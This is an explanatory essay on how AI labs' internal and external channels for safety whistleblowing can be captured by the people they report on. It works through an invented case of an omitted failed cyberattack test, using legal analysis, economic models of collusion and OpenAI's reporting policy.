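# Designing AI lab reporting channels that the reported party cannot capture

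## How a safety concern moves from an AI lab employee to someone who can act

A reporting channel is the path an employee's concern follows, from the first conversation or web form to a decision and any resulting changes. Companies have long run such channels for fraud and harassment. At AI labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models), these channels also have to handle AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is a belief that a model, or the way the lab handles it, could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The reporter is the person who raises the concern, the reported party is the person, team or company whose conduct it is about, and the recipient is whoever receives the report and decides what happens to it next.

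Reporting becomes risky when the recipient works for the reported party, takes its money or needs its goodwill, as is usual at an AI lab. The company pays the compliance officer's salary, and an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the company grants access. Such a recipient may still do the job well, but the reporter cannot easily know this beforehand, and a wrong guess can end the reporter's career.

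### One invented report, stage by stage

Suppose an evaluation engineer at a lab tests whether a new model will help someone carry out a cyberattack, and with a little coaxing it produces a workable plan. A week later, the engineer reads the launch review, the file the lab's leaders use to decide whether to release the model, and finds no mention of the test. The engineer believes a research executive, who has promised the model within two weeks, told the team to leave the result out.

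An engineer who reports that a model failed a safety test could be wrong. The test may have had a bug, or a newer version of the model may have passed it. The people who run a working channel have to find out, and they handle the report in five stages: receipt, triage, investigation, decision and remedy.

At the receipt stage, the engineer reports the concern to someone, who records it. Without a record, a conversation with a manager in the corridor leaves nothing anyone can check later.

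In triage, the recipient decides how urgent the report is, what kind of problem it describes and who should handle it. The recipient could treat the engineer's report as a technical disagreement about a test, a quarrel between colleagues, a breach of the lab's safety policy or a possible false statement to a regulator, and the choice determines who receives it. With launch two weeks away, a report that spends a month in the wrong queue arrives too late, even if someone then reads it carefully.

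The investigator then tries to establish what happened, which in this case requires the test logs, the exact version of the model, the edit history of the launch review, and the messages between the executive and the people who wrote the review. All of this is stored on the company's own systems. The investigator also has to hear from the executive, who can probably guess who reported the concern because only a handful of people ran the test.

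Next, someone, often not the investigator, has to decide whether the result belonged in the review and whether the launch should wait. A compliance officer who is good at interviewing witnesses may have no authority over a release and may be unable to judge how serious a failed cyberattack test is.

A full remedy addresses both the danger and any punishment the engineer received for speaking up. The lab can address the danger by putting the test back into the review, delaying the launch, or restricting a model it has already released. Either part of the remedy can happen without the other. For example, a court might award a fired engineer back pay two years later, while the model has been on sale the whole time.

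### Who might receive the report

The engineer can report the concern through at least eight channels. Four are internal, meaning the recipient is part of the company, and four are external. Few of these channels can take a report through all five stages alone.

| Recipient | Channel | What it can do about the missing test | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Internal | Raise the omission with the launch team the same day | Overrule a senior executive |
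| Compliance team | Internal | Open a formal investigation and interview staff | Judge the technical risk or stop a launch |
| Internal safety committee | Internal | Assess the result and recommend a delay | Assess results that nobody has submitted |
| Board committee | Internal | Question executives and instruct them | Check the technical facts without staff help |
| Outside evaluator | External | Rerun the test, given access to the model | Order the company to do anything |
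| Government agency | External | Demand documents or impose penalties, where a statute allows | Act outside the powers its statute gives it |
| Court | External | Compensate or reinstate a punished reporter | Act before somebody brings a legal claim |
| Press | External | Publish, and so put pressure on the company | Compel evidence or order a remedy |

Some of these recipients also affect what the engineer can learn. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees request a summary of test results and of the internal safety committee's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Such a summary can help an employee notice that a test is missing.

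Staff may not talk to outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons. Employees with confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them, and staff may not want to spoil a launch or a rise in the company's value, which can act as a collective reward. An employee with a concern probably also owns equity, and so would gain personally from that rise.

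The press reaches more people than any other channel but has the least control over what a lab does. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any equity would have vested. Coxon announced the resignation in a post and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had drawn more than 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed Coxon, who had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Public attention on that scale can embarrass a company, but it doesn't give the public access to the company's test logs.

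### Why the evidence sits inside the company

Developers know what safety problems came up while they were building a model and how it did on internal tests, but much of this information never reaches policymakers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Models that a lab uses only internally are even harder to oversee. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out that such systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Regulators therefore rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

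Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, list other sources of information, such as safety evaluations before release, third-party audits, registration rules and reports of incidents after release, but observe that the United States had made few of these mandatory. They argue that often only the people who helped build a model will be able to identify its risks.

The engineer's case suggests that some facts are harder for outsiders to discover than others. Once the model is public, an outside researcher could well discover that it helps with cyberattacks, but not that the lab already knew or that someone removed the result from the file. Only a few employees witnessed those facts, and the documents are on servers that the reported party's employer controls.

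### Dangerous but legal

Suppose the engineer decides to tell a government agency. Whether the law forbids retaliation, meaning harm the company does to the engineer because of the report, may depend on which law the executive broke.

An AI lab employee who reports a serious danger may have no legal protection if the danger breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk and breach its own policy without violating any existing law, while many whistleblower protections cover only reports of violations. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important of the older statutes for lab employees, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in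 California. The section protects workers who report a breach of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company, but not workers who report a grave danger that breaches nothing. No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report such dangers; Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railroad and food workers.

Bullock and Arnold consider a hypothetical case in which a routine evaluation shows that a new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Anxious to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, then publicly misrepresents the test results. Even so, Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling an agency in confidence would have any legal recourse. The engineer has a weaker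 case, since the omission so far appears only in an internal document.

Trade secret law adds a second problem. Test results and details of a model's weaknesses may well count as trade secrets, and an employee who discloses those wrongfully risks a lawsuit or even a criminal charge. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover safety concerns that involve no suspected violation.

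Legislators have a reason to limit which disclosures they protect. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one well-placed employee. Illinois protects disclosures based on a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and the employee doesn't need to name a broken law. California's newer AI statute, SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, also protects disclosures that don't name a broken law, but only for catastrophic risks above a threshold that LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A federal bill closer to the Illinois standard was still before Congress in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed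 it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Much of the current interest in these gaps dates from May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main findings. The agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI threatened that it could prevent the equity from being sold.

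Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign. Kokotajlo had already tried to raise safety concerns inside the company. In a New York Times story of June 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, Kokotajlo described telling the chief executive, Sam Altman, a year earlier that the company should "pivot to safety". By this account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo also said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft learned only afterwards of tests in India that it had not approved, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft disputed this and said that the tests had used no OpenAI model. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, the vast majority of the researcher's net worth.

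Soon after the Vox story, on 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides. Altman apologised and denied having known about the equity provision, though Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing it. The release did not cover confidentiality duties, and Kokotajlo was still bound by his, as TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* noted. In the same position, the hypothetical engineer could leave and call the lab reckless, but could not safely describe the missing test.

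On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, left them free to raise their worries only with their own employers, who might be the ones neglecting the problem. They asked companies to commit to four things:

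1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those same recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
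4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that people should use it first.

OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Others wanted more detail from the signatories. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the Times interview, about the disputed Microsoft tests, but acknowledged that the agreements might have kept the signatories from saying more. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had little to reveal or were not free to speak.

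Since then, labs have made the most progress in putting their rules in writing. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, the first frontier lab to do so, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen by January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports lab employees, tracked the changes in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). By then, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy of either kind. The new OpenAI policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and gives the compliance team the central role in handling them. AIWI could not tell from the text how independent that team is of the company's lawyers and executives.

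## What it means for a reporting channel to be captured

A reporting channel is captured if the reported party has the power to stop, narrow, delay or expose a report made through it, whether or not they use that power. Employees can usually read in a lab's published policy where to send a concern, but not who can put pressure on the recipient afterwards. In the case of the missing cyberattack test, the research executive could stop the report by getting the compliance team to close it, or narrow it so that a deleted result is treated as a disagreement about test methods. Delaying the report until after the launch, which is two weeks away, would work just as well. Exposure means that the executive finds out who complained, which may not affect this report but will discourage the next one.

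The definition covers unused power because the engineer must decide whether to report before knowing how anyone will behave. An executive who can dismiss the compliance officer may never intend to, but neither the engineer nor the officer can rely on that.

Capture also depends on whom the report is about. A compliance team that answers to the chief executive can investigate a junior researcher freely, but has much less freedom when the report names the chief executive. It therefore makes little sense to call a channel captured without saying by whom. By this definition, a company's top leadership has captured almost every internal channel to some degree, even where the compliance team is honest, because the definition concerns the team's position rather than its conduct.

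### Six questions to ask about a channel

Capture can happen at six control points, and each comes down to a question about who controls something.

| Control point | Question | If the research executive controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and budget | Who appoints, pays and can remove the recipient? | The executive can remind the compliance officer that a contract is up for renewal |
| Scope | Who decides whether a concern is in scope? | The report becomes a "technical dispute" and goes back to the executive's own team |
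| Identity | Who learns the reporter's identity? | The engineer moves to a worse project the following month |
| Evidence | Who controls the evidence? | The investigator gets the final launch review without its edit history |
| Outcome | Who decides the outcome? | The executive votes on whether the omission mattered |
| Right to go elsewhere | Can reporter or recipient go elsewhere without permission? | Once the company closes the case, nobody else hears of it |

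The power to remove the person who receives reports probably matters more than the power to appoint them. If the chief executive chooses a compliance officer but only the board can dismiss them, the officer has some room to investigate the chief executive. An officer on a contract that management renews every year has much less. Management can also use the budget to limit an investigation less visibly, by keeping the investigator in post but declining to pay for someone who can read test logs. US inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste inside federal agencies, face pressure over both removal and budgets.

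Scope is easy to overlook because a recipient can decide in a minute whether a report falls within it, without anyone thinking of that as a decision. Omitting the test may not have broken any law, so a channel that accepts only reports of illegal conduct would exclude the engineer's concern before anyone looked into it.

An anonymous web form doesn't guarantee anonymity, because an investigator's questions about the test will point to the few people who ran it. Getting evidence is a problem for external channels too, because even a government agency with the power to demand documents has to know which ones to demand.

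The right to report elsewhere limits the damage when a channel is captured. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a reporting ladder for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with employee-like access inside a lab. Serious findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the problem is grave or unresolved, and in exceptional cases to a government body. The paper acknowledges that the outside steps may be hard to establish while labs host assessors voluntarily. It therefore also recommends that individual evaluators be free to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the lab or their own employer, and that contracts exempt such reports from confidentiality. Protection from the employer matters because an evaluation firm that wants more business from the lab has its own reason to keep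 an evaluator quiet.

One bad answer out of the six can be enough for a channel to be captured, so counting the good answers would be a mistake. For example, an investigator who never sees the edit history can't establish that anyone removed the test, even if the investigator is wholly independent.

### Failures that look like capture

Reports also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the reported party. The recipient may not understand why a model that needs "a little coaxing" is dangerous, or may have three hundred expenses and harassment cases to handle first. Or the recipient may have the test rerun, find a bug in it and close the case in good faith. All of these look much the same as capture to the engineer, who hears nothing for weeks and then gets a polite note.

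One way to distinguish capture from a backlog or a lack of expertise is to compare a report about somebody with power over the recipient to the same report, with the same evidence, about somebody without it. A backlog would delay both, and an investigator who can't read test logs would misread both. If only the reports about powerful people stall, capture becomes a much better explanation. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. More staff will shorten a queue, and technical training will help an investigator who lacks expertise, but neither removes an executive's power to end the investigator's career.

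The comparison can mislead, since a reported party can also cause the other failures. Managers who set the compliance budget can create a backlog without interfering in any individual case. Honest disagreement is even harder to distinguish from capture, because a recipient who depends on an executive and also agrees with them may be unable to say why they agree. Requiring written reasons helps, as does adding a second reviewer whose job is safe.

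The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where people have used it loosely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers use it to explain almost any regulatory failure. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars and senators have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted it.

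Their own definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is much stricter. Regulation has to move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Applying this definition requires some account of what the public interest is. Carpenter admitted to ProMarket that this is hard to pin down, and suggested looking at what Congress wrote into statute.

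Channel capture is a more modest claim. It can concern a single report, and it requires neither bad intent nor a judgment about what the public interest required. An outsider can look for it in employment contracts, committee charters and budget rules before anyone files a report. However, a finding of channel capture shows only that an executive could have buried the report. Showing that the executive did so requires further evidence, of the kind that Carpenter and Moss so often find missing. Moss and Carpenter also conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", and a channel can likewise protect a reporter's identity well but evidence poorly.

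### Hard cases

Suppose the compliance officer is honest and owns two million dollars of company stock. If a delayed launch would cut the share price by 5%, upholding the engineer's report would cost the officer $100,000. That is a serious conflict of interest, but whether it amounts to capture depends on who controls the stock. If the officer owns it outright and can sell it freely, the executive can't take it away as punishment for an inconvenient finding. If the shares have yet to vest, or if the company can block their sale, as OpenAI threatened to do to a departing employee, management can use them to pressure the officer. Whether this counts as capture doesn't depend on the officer's honesty, though that honesty greatly affects what happens.

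The board member who approved the disputed launch is a more awkward case, because the investigation has yet to establish what the member knew. If the executive hid the test from the board, the member was misled and might be furious about it. If the member saw the result and approved the launch anyway, the report is partly about the member, who would then be deciding a complaint against themselves. The sensible course is to treat the member as a reported party and recuse them from the case from the beginning, because waiting for proof of involvement would let them take part in the case while others investigate their role.

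A lab can decline to renew an outside evaluator's contract, even though the evaluator isn't on its staff. That power means the lab as a whole has captured the channel at the first control point, but the research executive may not have if someone else at the lab chooses the evaluators.

Loyalty makes the definition less clear. If a board member has been friends with the reported executive for twenty years, a phone call from the executive might be enough to stop the report, even though the executive controls neither the member's seat nor their pay. This kind of influence can't be identified from a contract, so it is probably better to treat it as a reason for recusal than to broaden the definition of capture to include friendships.

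### Tirole's model: buying the recipient's silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows how productive they are, but the owner sees only the output, which depends on both productivity and effort. A productive worker can therefore make little effort and blame the low output on a hard job. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it, and the owner can't tell a supervisor who hid proof from one who found none.

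The worker gains if the proof stays hidden, and will pay the supervisor up to the amount of that gain to hide it. The supervisor will accept any bribe larger than the owner's reward for producing the proof. If the worker's gain exceeds that reward, both do better by colluding, and the owner learns nothing. An owner who foresees this can reward the supervisor for proof by at least as much as the worker would pay to suppress it. The owner can also rewrite the worker's contract so that hiding the proof is worth less, which makes collusion cheaper to prevent but weakens the worker's incentive to work hard. In Tirole's model, the owner generally does some of each, so the organisation bears a cost even when it prevents collusion.

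At the lab, the compliance officer is the supervisor, the research executive is the worker and the board is the owner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the executive will lose a bonus worth 100 if the missing test comes to light, and that finding it will improve the officer's standing with the board by an amount worth 30. Any favour worth between 30 and 100 in return for the officer's silence will leave both of them better off. The favour could be cash, a promotion or a bigger team. The board can prevent such a deal by making the discovery worth more than 100 to the officer, or by paying bonuses that don't depend on launch dates, so that the executive has less to hide.

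If the executive can also get the officer fired, at a cost to the officer of 150, the board would have to offer more than 250 to be sure of hearing about the test, because the reward has to outweigh both the lost job and the largest favour. Taking away the power to fire would cost far less. This is the strongest theoretical reason for putting the recipient's job at the top of the list of control points.

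Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. The first is that everyone is self-interested, whereas many compliance officers would report the test without a reward. The second is that the owner wants to know the truth. If the board wants to meet the launch date as much as the executive does, nobody inside the company is rewarding the officer for evidence, and fixing the officer's contract won't help.

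A reported party can also act earlier, by arranging for the recipient not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring. This leaves less of a trace than hiding a document, because there is no document to hide. They found that the owner can ignore the danger when monitoring is easy and likely to turn something up. This is a reason for a lab to give investigators direct access to the test logs. If they have to ask the executive's team for each file, monitoring is harder and a recipient has a ready excuse for not doing it.

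Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, studied a reported party who pays an investigator to destroy evidence, and found that keeping the investigator's own rewards secret can help. Suppose the executive would pay up to 100, and everyone knows that the investigator earns 50 for delivering the evidence. An offer of 51 works every time. If the board instead draws the reward at random between 0 and 100 and tells only the investigator, the average reward is still 50, but the executive has to guess the amount. The executive's best offer is then 50, which fails half the time. Ortner and Chassang show that random rewards help only in some cases, depending on what each side already knows, and it's hard to picture a company running its compliance department this way. But a reported party who doesn't know what a recipient stands to gain will find it harder to make the right offer.

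### Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model: hiding the report inside the response

In Tirole's model, the reported party tries to influence the recipient. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), consider one who tries to influence the reporter instead. Their recipient is honest and wants to act on reports. The reported party can't see the reports but can see whether the recipient intervenes, and can threaten to punish the reporter if that happens.

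Under the most natural rule, the board reviews a launch file only when somebody complains. The executive makes it known that the engineer will suffer if a review ever happens. The engineer stays silent, so no review takes place and the executive never has to carry out the threat. An honest and responsive board in effect reveals every complaint to the executive, because a review happens only when somebody has talked.

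Suppose the board also reviews a random quarter of the launches that draw no complaint. Even if the engineer stays silent, the executive will face a review one time in four, and will then have to either punish an engineer who did as told or show that the threat was empty. If punishing a good engineer means a loss of 60 to the executive, in lost work and perhaps a lawsuit, the threat now carries an average loss of 15 per launch, where before it carried none. Once the average loss is large enough, the threat is no longer worth making.

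Random reviews also make it harder for the executive to infer whether the engineer complained. If the executive initially thought there was a 20% chance of a complaint, a review raises that to 100% under the first rule but only to 50% under the second, where complaints lead to reviews of 20 launches in every 100 and another 20 are reviewed at random.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a recipient who responds too faithfully to reports will stop receiving them, so the response has to be partly random. Random checks work well for this in a factory with hundreds of supervisors. But a frontier lab may release only a few major models a year, and reviewing a random quarter of them would do little to protect someone who reports. Reviewing the test record of every launch would be better, because a review would then not reveal whether anyone had complained. The investigator would also need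 to pull the logs of many tests, because requesting one particular log would suggest that someone had complained about that test.

In this model, a channel's statistics can mislead, because a year without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that threats deterred people from reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that recipients can still learn from unverified reports, but only by accounting for how their own policy changes what people are willing to say.

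A field experiment supports the central idea. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) phoned 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and asked whether their supervisors had harassed them. Some workers answered directly. For the others, the survey system used "hard garbling", which kept every "yes" but switched a random share of "no" answers to "yes". A worker whose "yes" leaked could then plausibly say the system had switched it. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. With garbling, the estimates rose to 5.7% and 7.7%. The estimate for threatening behaviour rose less, from 9.9% to 13.5%.

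Those estimates come from arithmetic. If the system switches a share *g* of the "no" answers to "yes", and a share *y* of the recorded answers are "yes", then the true share of people who said yes is (*y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). For example, if the system switches a fifth of the "no" answers and 25% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is 6.25%.

The researchers also tried leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, but this alone had no reliable effect. This result should be read with some caution because they had promised everyone confidentiality, and VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that trust-building might matter more where assurances are weaker. Still, being able to deny a report seems to have mattered more to these workers than leaving details off it, which should worry a lab whose main protection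 for reporters is a form with no name field.

The same data are a reason not to wait for a second witness before opening a case. Among teams in which at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did, so a recipient who insisted on corroboration would have missed most of these teams.

With garbling, a computer may have made up any given answer, so nobody can fire a supervisor over one. VoxDev suggests milder responses, such as training or a closer annual review, and further investigation before anything harsher. Chassang and Christian Zehnder also found in laboratory experiments (*Secure Survey Design in Organizations*) that garbling worked better than direct questions, though some participants made false accusations. A lab's board could use a garbled survey to learn how often staff see safety results go missing, but it couldn't find the engineer's test that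 way, because somebody would have to say which test it was.

### Three recipients who may be only one

Having several recipients makes a report harder to suppress when they decide independently, but labs often present the number alone as a safeguard. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the engineer sends the report to a compliance officer, a safety committee and a board committee, and each has a 0.6 probability of suppressing it. If they decide independently, all three suppress it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so the report gets through about 78% of the time. If all three answer to the executive, they in effect make a single decision, and the report gets through 40% of the time.

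The engineer values action on the report at 10 and faces a 0.3 chance of being exposed and punished, a loss of 20. The expected loss is therefore 6.

| Recipients | Chance the report gets through | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the engineer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 78.4% | 7.84 | 6 | Yes |
| Three, all answering to the executive | 40% | 4 | 6 | No |
| Three, independent, exposure risk of 0.4 | 78.4% | 7.84 | 8 | No |

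The last row accounts for more people knowing about the report. If using three recipients raises the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.4, the engineer goes back to staying silent, even though the recipients are fully independent. The engineer's choice changes at a chance of about 0.39.

The best number of recipients depends on how likely each one is to reveal the engineer's name. Suppose the original 0.3 chance of exposure arises because each of the three recipients has an 11% chance of revealing it. The engineer's expected net gain would then be about 1.8 from telling one recipient, about 2.2 from telling two independent recipients, and about 1.8 again from telling all three, because the third adds more to the expected loss from exposure than to the expected benefit. If the second recipient answers to the same executive as the first, the report's chance of success stays at 40% while the risk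 of exposure nearly doubles, to 21%. The expected loss is then slightly larger than the expected benefit, so an engineer who would have told one recipient tells nobody.

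## Recusal: AI labs' own reporting channels

With two weeks until launch, the engineer has good reasons to start inside the company. A manager or compliance officer can open the launch file the same afternoon, while a government agency would first have to learn that the file exists. Colleagues who build models can usually tell a serious test result from a bug faster than outsiders can. An internal report also keeps the attack plan secret, so the engineer avoids a trade secret claim and doesn't help attackers. And if someone left the test out by mistake, they can put it back without a scandal.

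About three-quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had first raised the problem internally, according to 2021 figures in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). But AIWI also reports that people who went to their employer first account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The first figure covers only award winners, so the two can't be combined into a reliable estimate of risk, but if they described the same group, reporting internally first would carry about six times the risk of retaliation. An internal report alerts the employer, so the engineer who starts there gives up the protection of a confidential tip, which a company can't punish if it never hears about it.

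Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* cites a 2024 global study in which tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases, three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. But in many of those cases, the company was probably the victim, and its managers wanted to catch the thief. The research executive who left out the test was helping the company meet its launch date, so the engineer can't count on managers being as keen to find out.

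The usual safeguard against this inside a company is recusal, which means keeping anyone named in a report out of its handling.

### Evidence from two million hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such hotlines, which also supplies Anthropic's. They measured how actively each company used its hotline by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. They compared this with the fines and major lawsuits that followed.

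Companies with more hotline reports could have turned out to face more fines and lawsuits, if reports are a sign of a troubled company, or fewer, if they mean that employees trust the hotline and managers fix problems early.

In an earlier version of their study, covering about 900 companies, Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier hotlines had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. According to their summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busier hotline than five-sixths of its peers. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Higher hotline use was not associated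 with more reports to regulators.

These are correlations, and good management could explain both the busy hotlines and the lack of lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders used their hotlines less, as did companies showing signs of misstated earnings. They controlled for other differences between companies, but honest leadership is hard to control for. All the companies had a NAVEX hotline, so the study can't show what happens without one. They also couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't judge for themselves which were true or serious.

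The mix of reports is a bigger problem for applying the study to AI labs. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, business integrity 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8%, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting 0.7%. No category isolates reports that a senior executive hid a product's dangers, which is where capture is most likely. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of harm when the danger is legal. If the lab launches the model without the test and nobody gets hurt that year, the channel would count as a success in a study like this.

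The study does support Chassang and Padró i Miquel's warning about channels that receive no reports. Stubben and Welch (2018) recount in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* hearing from compliance officers that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. A company can achieve that by not telling employees about the hotline. They also found that fast-growing companies used their hotlines less, which is worrying for AI labs.

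### OpenAI's two tracks

The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026 sends misconduct and AI safety concerns down separate tracks.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Conflict check | Before a team takes the case | None mentioned |
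| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days, as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Who settles it | The "appropriate manager", after hearing the investigator's findings | Compliance and the experts, unless they escalate it |
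| Check for retaliation afterwards | Possible for some cases, after 30 to 45 days | None mentioned |

The engineer's report could go down either track. OpenAI counts intentionally breaking its policies on testing AI as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with its safety framework and gaps in its launch process as AI safety concerns. The track may depend on whether the research executive left the test out on purpose, which the engineer suspects but can't prove without an investigation. The report could therefore end up on the track without an investigation because nobody has investigated yet. OpenAI doesn't specify who chooses the track, though it is probably Compliance, which oversees the review of reports. An engineer who wants an investigation should explicitly allege an intentional breach of policy.

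On the safety track, Compliance and the experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. This could work well for the engineer, since a launch review that omits a failed cyberattack test clearly lacks information. But they may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already has "appropriate stakeholder involvement", and the research executive is presumably one of those stakeholders. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

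This informality makes some sense because researchers often disagree about safety, and formal investigations would turn ordinary arguments into accusations. OpenAI also points out that people need a lot of context to evaluate these concerns, so it encourages staff to raise them in normal discussions first. But the safety track is designed for differences of opinion, and the engineer is making a factual claim that someone removed a result.

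OpenAI doesn't state who appoints the head of Compliance or who can dismiss them. Its appendix for EU countries calls Compliance "the impartial function" for overseeing reports but doesn't explain what makes it impartial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies for its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI answered that its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without approval. But when asked how those staff get technical expertise, it selected only the option of consulting internal AI experts. None of the companies that answered that question selected the option of a budget for outside experts that doesn't need management's approval. The right to bring in outside experts protects an investigation much less if the reported party's colleagues control the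 money to pay them.

Staff can report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can message the reporter through the line without learning who they are, and OpenAI says it has no access to identifying metadata. For AI safety concerns, however, the advice to discuss the problem first weakens this protection. If the engineer argues with the launch team on Monday and an anonymous report about the same test arrives on Thursday, the executive can guess who sent it.

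Evidence is harder to protect. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its computer systems as theft, unless the law protects doing so. The rule makes sense when a document contains a workable plan for a cyberattack, but it also keeps the only copies of the test logs where the executive's team may be able to reach them. OpenAI could lower this risk by locking the logs and the launch file's edit history as soon as a report arrives, but its policy doesn't mention this step.

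Even on the misconduct track, the investigator takes the findings to the appropriate manager "for alignment" on the outcome and any discipline, and so doesn't have the final say. When the report is about a research executive, that manager could well be the chief executive. OpenAI may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.

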